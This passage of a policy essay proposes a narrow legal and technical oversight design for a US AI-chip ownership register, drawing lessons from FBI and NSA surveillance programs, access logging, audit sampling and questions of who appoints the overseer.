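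People who chat with Birch's model wouldn't appear in any of the three records, which is the main reason a chip register is less intrusive than most of the surveillance in the earlier cases. That would change if officials began to monitor what the chips were doing.

### The proposers' safeguards and the critics' doubts

Sastry and colleagues ask what "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" could do with a chip register, and want governments to answer that before setting one up. They would exclude small-scale computing, limit access to sensitive data and regularly reconsider which technologies to control. They also hope future hardware could use a single yes-or-no signal to prove that a company is complying, so the regulator wouldn't need to see anything else.

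Egan and Heim argue that customer checks can work without sacrificing privacy, since cloud companies already have the usage data. That is a good reason to think the checks would be cheap, but it doesn't show that they would protect privacy. Birch gave Alder its details to rent chips, and would reasonably see a report to the government as a different use of them.

McKernon and colleagues want their model register to be confidential, to collect only what it needs, and not to require a license. But one of their four reasons for creating it is that it would "enable the development of new regulation". A legislature might well want to learn about an industry before regulating it, but this reason makes later expansion part of the plan, so it is hard to say which uses would go beyond the original purpose.

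Critics disagree about whether these schemes would be too strong or too weak. Sastry and colleagues cite Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard on the danger of giving a central authority too much control over computing, and add that a database of the industry's secrets would attract spies. Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, worries that the Chip Security Act is too weak. Companies can move incriminating items off site before a predictable inspection, so she wants random or short-notice visits and faster deadlines. Those changes would help the law serve its original purpose better, but would also give officials more information about owners who had done nothing wrong.

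A chip register may also become less useful with time. If developers learn to train dangerous models on fewer or more ordinary chips, a list of the largest owners will miss more of these developers. Officials could then close the register, as the NSA did with its last phone-records program, though the Trump administration still wanted to keep the legal power to run that program.

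## An oversight design for a narrow compute registry

The law behind the imagined chip register was meant only to stop smuggling, but it let Commerce expand the register through new forms and memos. A narrower law could have the seven parts in the table below. Several draw on the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), a plan for rewriting the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on the records that federal agencies keep about individuals. The plan doesn't discuss chips, so applying it to them is an inference, as is applying the lessons the table draws from the surveillance cases.

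| Part | Origin of the idea | Case that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of uses | Cases, plus a published proposal for a public list of purposes | Section 215 and section 94, which governments read very broadly |
| Custodian separate from the users | Cases | FBI exigent letters |
| Log of every access | Published proposal | FBI searches of Section 702 data |
| Opposing lawyer for new uses | Existing law for the FISA Court, extended here | The 2006 phone-records order |
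| Inspectors who can suspend access | Published proposal for the access, cases for the suspension | MI5's data stores, ICE's phone-location data |
| Publication deadlines with a penalty | Cases | The secret FISA Court opinion of March 2026 |
| Expiry unless a review is complete | Cases, plus a published proposal for locking expired data | The lapse of Section 702 |

### A closed list of uses

The law would name each permitted use, the agency allowed to make it and the data that agency may see. For the chip register, two uses might be enough:

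- Customs officers may check the serial numbers of chips they find in a shipment.
- Commerce may compare an owner's reported purchases and sales with an inspector's count of the chips.

The law would ban all other uses of the registry, including tax and immigration enforcement. It would also fix the 1,000-chip threshold and the storage period. It would leave out phrases such as "relevant to" and "for national security", because governments have stretched their meaning before.

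The ban has to override the government's other powers too. Otherwise the FBI could demand the records with a subpoena, or an official could hand them over without one, much as the Justice Department decided that phone companies could volunteer some of their records.

The Office of Rep. Trahan wants agencies to publish a searchable entry for each legal purpose before they process any data for it. Each entry would list the law that authorizes the purpose, the data involved and the agencies that receive it. The proposal is modeled on Estonia, where every automated request between government databases needs a legal basis that the public can look up. A former Estonian official calls this "a machine-enforced separation of powers". If the chip register had such entries, Alder's lawyers could spot a new use of the data on the day its entry appeared.

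Software can enforce some of the list. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the system refuses to run a search of Section 702 data when an FBI agent states that the search is only for evidence of a crime. But the agent chooses the stated purpose from a menu, so the block is much better at preventing honest mistakes than lies.

The companies would also need a way to enforce the list in court. The Privacy Act is a poor model because, to win damages, people usually have to prove that an agency broke the law intentionally or willfully and that they lost money as a result. Its maximum fine for an official who illegally discloses records is $5,000. The register's law could instead let an owner ask a judge to stop a banned use and order the data deleted, a remedy the Office of Rep. Trahan proposes for individuals.

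A fixed purpose may not cover new dangers. Suppose thieves steal a dangerous AI model and the FBI believes they are running it on about 2,000 chips. The register could show who owns that many, but the closed list of permitted uses would forbid the search. The law could let a judge approve a single emergency search to prevent deaths, with permission ending after 14 days unless Congress votes to add the use to the list. Under the 2018 law on "about" collection, by contrast, the collection could resume if Congress did nothing.

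This would still exclude some good uses, and a sensible addition to the list could wait as long as the Remote Access Security Act has. That delay is the drawback of keeping the decision away from the department that wants the data.

### A custodian that gives short answers

A small office with no enforcement duties would hold the register and answer questions from other agencies. Suppose customs officers in Los Angeles open a crate labeled as spare parts and find 200 H100s. They send the serial numbers to the office, which replies that a seller delivered these chips to Alder in Columbus and that nobody has reported a resale. The officers can now call Alder without having learned anything about its other 49,800 chips.

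The exigent letters show what can happen when the people who hold records sit beside the people who want them. The FBI now separates the two roles in one narrow area, the rare permitted searches for evidence of a crime. If a lawyer approves such a search, technical staff run it and pass on the results.

Egan and Heim would put their customer-check scheme entirely within Commerce, from design to enforcement. That has advantages, since Commerce knows the chip trade and a separate custodian would have to hire its own experts and add a step to every inquiry. But Commerce also issues export licenses, so its officials would have many reasons besides finding smugglers to look at the register.

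A committee of the agencies that use the data would make a bad custodian. The Privacy Act requires agencies that match their databases to have boards approve the matching. Robert Gellman, a privacy expert quoted by the Office of Rep. Trahan, writes that at some agencies, offices approve each other's proposals so that their own will get through.

### Collecting less and proving more

The most dependable protection is to leave data out. The register needs serial numbers, owners and sites, but not Alder's customers, its prices or the names of its staff. Immigration officers can't use it to find foreign workers if it doesn't list any workers. But investigators will sometimes have to ask Alder for more information, which could warn a dishonest owner.

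Agencies can also compare records without exchanging them by using hashes. A hash is a code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The same text always produces the same hash, but nobody can run the calculation backward. The food-aid program SNAP uses hashes to find people enrolled in two states at once. State agencies convert names, Social Security numbers and birth dates into hashes and send the hashes to a clearinghouse, which can spot duplicates without storing anyone's identity. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the system went live in February 2024 and operates in 11 states, and the rest are due to join by October 2027.

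A foreign customs service could check seized chips against the American register in a similar way. Serial numbers follow patterns, though, so a spy who obtained the hashes could calculate the hash of every possible number and look for matches. To prevent this, the two sides would have to mix a secret key into the calculation and guard the key.

Zero-knowledge proofs go further, because they let someone prove a statement about hidden numbers. Suppose Alder bought 60,000 chips, resold 10,000 and says it holds the rest. It publishes each figure in a locked form that it can't change later. Anyone can then check that purchases minus sales equal stock, without learning any of the three figures. Some cryptocurrencies already hide payment amounts this way, so the method is ready for simple sums. However, it proves only that Alder's figures are consistent, so somebody still has to count the chips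 in Columbus.

An agreement to limit AI training would require verifying what the chips are doing, which is harder. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judged that cloud companies could probably recognize a large training run, and measure the computing it used, from billing records and basic technical data. But the companies couldn't confirm which data a customer had trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without seeing its code and data. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing" would eventually let customers prove such details while keeping the rest hidden.

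So a government could use hashed matching and proofs of simple totals now, and could probably get rough measurements of large training runs from cloud companies. According to the 2024 assessment, private proofs about training data and safety tests still needed research. An agreement on who may own chips would therefore be much easier to check than one on how developers train their models.

### A log of every access

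For each request, the log would record who made it, when, the listed use it fell under, the facts given to support it, and the records returned. It would also record anything the person then did with the results, such as filtering, copying or exporting them.

Users should have to enter a reason before the system runs a search. Until September 2023, FBI agents could search first and explain afterward, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that some found ways to read the results without explaining. The log should also include refused searches. The FBI keeps no record of the sensitive searches that its deputy director turned down, so the inspector general couldn't examine what standard he had applied.

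Someone who misuses the register may try to edit the log afterward, but hashes can expose the change. Each entry would contain the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changed entry 5,000, its hash would no longer match the one stored in entry 5,001. The culprit could hide the edit only by recalculating every later entry, so the custodian would send the newest hash to several outsiders every hour, and a rewritten log wouldn't match their copies. This method is inexpensive and proven, since web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch fake website certificates.

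The Office of Rep. Trahan wants agencies to send their logs automatically to an office in Congress. A partial precedent is the White House budget office's requirement, in place since 2021, that agencies keep detailed security logs and give them on request to the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. But under the Trahan plan, an agency could remove classified or privileged entries before sending the logs to Congress, and could abuse this to hide the worst ones. The agency should have to send the hash of every entry, even those it withholds. The congressional office could then count the missing entries and, if a judge later released one, confirm that nobody had altered it.

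The companies should also be able to see their part of the log. The Privacy Act already requires agencies to record most disclosures of a person's file and to show that person the list on request, except for disclosures to law enforcement. The Office of Rep. Trahan found no practical tool for using this right and proposes letting people view the list privately online. With a similar view of the register's log, Alder could notice that an agency had searched the company's records forty times in a week, which phone customers could not do when the NSA searched theirs.

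Immediate notice of a search would sometimes help smugglers. If Commerce suspects that Alder is diverting chips to China, Alder shouldn't learn of the search the next morning. The law could delay notice for six months and let a judge extend the delay if an investigation is still open. The custodian would still publish the total number of searches, including the secret ones.

### What an audit can and can't find

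Auditors can check a random sample of the log instead of reading all of it. If a share *p* of the logged accesses is improper, the chance that *n* random picks are all proper is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one improper access is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 percent and *n* at 300, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

| Share of accesses that are improper | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 3,000 |
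|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

Checking a few hundred entries is thus enough to detect common misuse, but detecting rare misuse takes thousands. If a sample of 300 entries contains no violations, the violation rate is probably below 1 percent, which could still mean dozens of violations in a log of 10,000 accesses.

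The formula also assumes that auditors recognize every improper access they review. If they recognize only half, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95 percent to 78 percent when *p* is 1 percent and the sample is 300. An official who invents a convincing reason for each search may escape detection entirely.

The Justice Department did an audit of this kind in 2024. It drew a random sample of 498 FBI searches that agents had labeled as not being about Americans and found four violations, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. That is 0.8 percent, but in a sample this small the true rate could plausibly have been from about 0.2 to 2 percent. One person can also account for many violations. Across several reviews, the department found 66 searches for Americans with the wrong label, and one person following outdated guidance had made 37 of them. When auditors find one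 bad access, they should check everything else that person did.

Now suppose the log has 10,000 entries, 100 of them improper. Suppose also that a technician has opened the register 500 times through a maintenance tool that doesn't write to the log, each time to sell information to one of Alder's competitors. The true rate of misuse is 600 out of 10,500, or 5.7 percent. Auditors who read every entry would find 100 violations and report a rate of 1 percent.

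If the technician's visits were the only misuse, *p* in the log would be zero, and so would the chance of finding misuse in a sample, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, for any *n*. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because none of the 500 visits is in the log. Hash chains wouldn't help either, since they reveal changed entries, not visits that were never logged. Investigating later may also be impossible. The Justice Department told the FISA Court that it "does not presently have access to historical data" for judging the FBI's uncounted filter searches, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*.

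To find unlogged access, auditors need evidence from outside the log. They could compare the number of records logged as opened with the number sent out according to the database's own counters. They could try every tool, including the maintenance ones, and check that each attempt appears in the log. They could also add a few fictitious companies to the registry, with working phone numbers. If a salesman calls one of them to offer cooling equipment, somebody has leaked the data. None of these methods is certain to work, but each can reveal problems that no sample of the log could.

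### An opposing lawyer for new uses

With a closed list, officials who want a new use will tend to argue that a listed one covers it. Commerce might claim, for example, that "chips they find in a shipment" includes chips that an informant expects to be in a shipment next month. The law would require a judge to approve any new reading, after hearing from a lawyer whose job is to oppose it. The FISA Court had no such lawyer in 2006, when it approved the phone-records order.

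This lawyer would need more freedom than the FISA Court's amici have. She would serve a fixed term, see the full log and choose which issues to raise. She could also bring a case herself if she found a use that nobody had submitted. Otherwise Commerce could avoid her by deciding that a change was too minor to mention.

The delay needn't be long. The government submitted its Section 702 rules to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court on January 17, 2025. The court appointed outside lawyers to help review them and ruled two months later, on March 18, though that review was much more complicated than a dispute over one phrase in a chip law. A lawyer who appears before the same few judges for years may start to avoid annoying them, which is a greater danger than delay, so her term should be short and she should be able to appeal.

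### Inspectors who can suspend access

Inspectors would have read-only accounts covering the whole register. They could arrive without warning and question staff. The Office of Rep. Trahan proposes read-only accounts, deadlines for officials to sit for interviews, and oversight staff who work inside an agency during an investigation. Without direct access, an overseer has to take the agency's word, as IPCO did with MI5's assurances.

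The Trahan plan would let the overseer issue only non-binding opinions. ICE kept using phone-location data after its inspector general recommended that it stop, which suggests that advice isn't enough. The register's inspectors should be able to suspend an agency's access for up to 30 days, after which a judge would decide whether to restore it. Sellers would keep filing reports during a suspension, so the register would have no gap if the judge restored access.

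Inspectors may hesitate to use this power, as Judge Walton and IPCO hesitated to stop surveillance after serious breaches. Some suspensions should therefore be automatic. For instance, if a tool failed to log an inspector's test search, it would shut down until engineers fixed it.

These checks could slow urgent work, and evidence from the FBI is mixed. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General was told that some requests for the deputy director's approval waited weeks or months. A shipment of chips would be gone after a delay that long. But one mid-sized field office has required a lawyer's approval for every search of Section 702 data since 2023, and staff there said that the lawyers weren't overburdened and that agents liked having the "top cover".

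For the chip register, routine checks of serial numbers would need only a logged reason, not prior approval. Anything unusual, such as exporting many records at once, would need the custodian's approval. If a shipment was about to leave, an officer could act first and justify it within three working days, the limit British law sets for urgent warrants. Officers could overuse this exception, but the FBI hasn't overused a similar one. Its figures list 243 approved batch searches between March 2022 and May 2025, and only three emergency ones without prior approval.

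### Deadlines and expiry

Every court ruling on the register, and every inspection report, would have to be published within 180 days. If any was late, agencies would lose access to the register on day 181. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the government missed a deadline of the same length for the FISA Court's opinion of March 2026. Agencies still went on using Section 702 data.

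Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report that names a suspected smuggler or explains how investigators found him could ruin a case. But a smuggler would rarely learn anything useful from a ruling on what the law means, so the government could black out names and methods and publish the reasoning. The opposing lawyer would check that the published version was fair, since an agency facing a deadline might otherwise release a meaningless one.

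The law would expire every three years unless Congress renewed it, and Congress couldn't vote on renewal until an independent review was complete. The reviewers would have to report how many smuggling cases the registry had helped solve and whether investigators could have solved them without it. The privacy board asked similar questions about the phone records only after the leak.

When the register's law expires, access to the data has to end too, which didn't happen when Section 702 lapsed. The law would therefore end every approval on the day it expires. The Office of Rep. Trahan proposes software that gives officials access for a specific purpose instead of to a whole database, and locks the data as soon as the legal purpose expires.

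If the custodian's engineers controlled that lock, the president could order them to open it. A safer method is to encrypt the register so that reading it takes two keys, one held by the custodian and the other by a federal court. The court's computer would supply its key automatically while the law was in force and stop when the law expired. This wouldn't protect copies made earlier, which is another reason to log and restrict exports.

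Members of Congress can use an expiry date to demand something unrelated, as the fight over Section 702 shows. In April 2026 the House attached a renewal to a bill that would also have barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, and the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone. President Trump later said he would oppose renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill, International Business Times UK reports. A useful register could lapse because of a similar dispute. An official who wanted it to lapse could also obstruct the review, so the law should allow one 90-day extension if the reviewers certify that somebody denied them records.

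### Who appoints the overseer

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably can't stop the president from dismissing an overseer who exercises executive power. Suspending another agency's access might count as executive power, even though it isn't an action against a private company. Putting all oversight in one office inside the executive branch is therefore risky, even if the statute includes strong job protections.

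Courts could appoint the overseer, because the Constitution lets Congress give judges the power to appoint lower-ranking officers. Judges have life tenure, so they don't need to please a president. But the Congressional Research Service says *Slaughter* leaves it unclear whether the president could dismiss an officer appointed by a court. Judges would also rule on complaints about a person they had chosen.

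Rep. Trahan's office would put the overseer in Congress, either in a new office or in the Government Accountability Office, outside the president's control. But it acknowledges that the overseer must not have powers that would make it an executive agency. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so an overseer in Congress could read and publish but almost certainly couldn't suspend access. The overseer might also be lenient when the same party controlled Congress and the White House.

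Several states could appoint an overseer together. A board chosen by the governors of New York, California and Illinois, for example, wouldn't depend on any one politician. The board would work best for a registry that the states ran themselves, because states couldn't force a federal agency to open its systems. Congress could still override the states' laws, and states that compete for data centers might be lenient with the companies that build them.

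An international body would be the hardest for any one government to capture. It would also suit a compute registry, because companies can move computing abroad, and Heim and colleagues argue that oversight of cloud companies will succeed only if many countries adopt it. But inspectors from rival countries would learn where American chips are, which the Pentagon would strongly oppose. A government could also refuse to admit inspectors or leave the agreement. An international body makes more sense for checking compliance with a future treaty than for monitoring who in Washington reads an American database.

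In the United States, no single office can easily have both the power to stop access and protection from the president, so it is probably best to divide the work. An office in Congress would receive the logs, inspect the register and publish its findings. A federal judge would decide whether to suspend access when the opposing lawyer or a registered company asked. Going to a judge is slower than letting inspectors act alone, so the automatic shutdowns would have to cover the first few days. It would be safer for the company to bring the case, since a court might doubt that a government lawyer can sue the government.

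The custodian would still belong to the executive branch, and the president could dismiss its leaders. Congress could limit the damage by requiring a supermajority for some decisions, another option on the Congressional Research Service's list. Suppose a five-member board runs the custodian's office, with three members from the president's party. It needs four votes to approve a large export or request an emergency search, but staff can continue routine serial-number checks without a vote. If the president fired the two members from the other party, the board couldn't approve large exports or request emergency searches until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement. Unlike at the privacy board, vacancies would restrict access to the data. A president with a friendly Senate could eventually fill the empty seats with allies, and the judge would then be the main obstacle to wider use of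 the registry.
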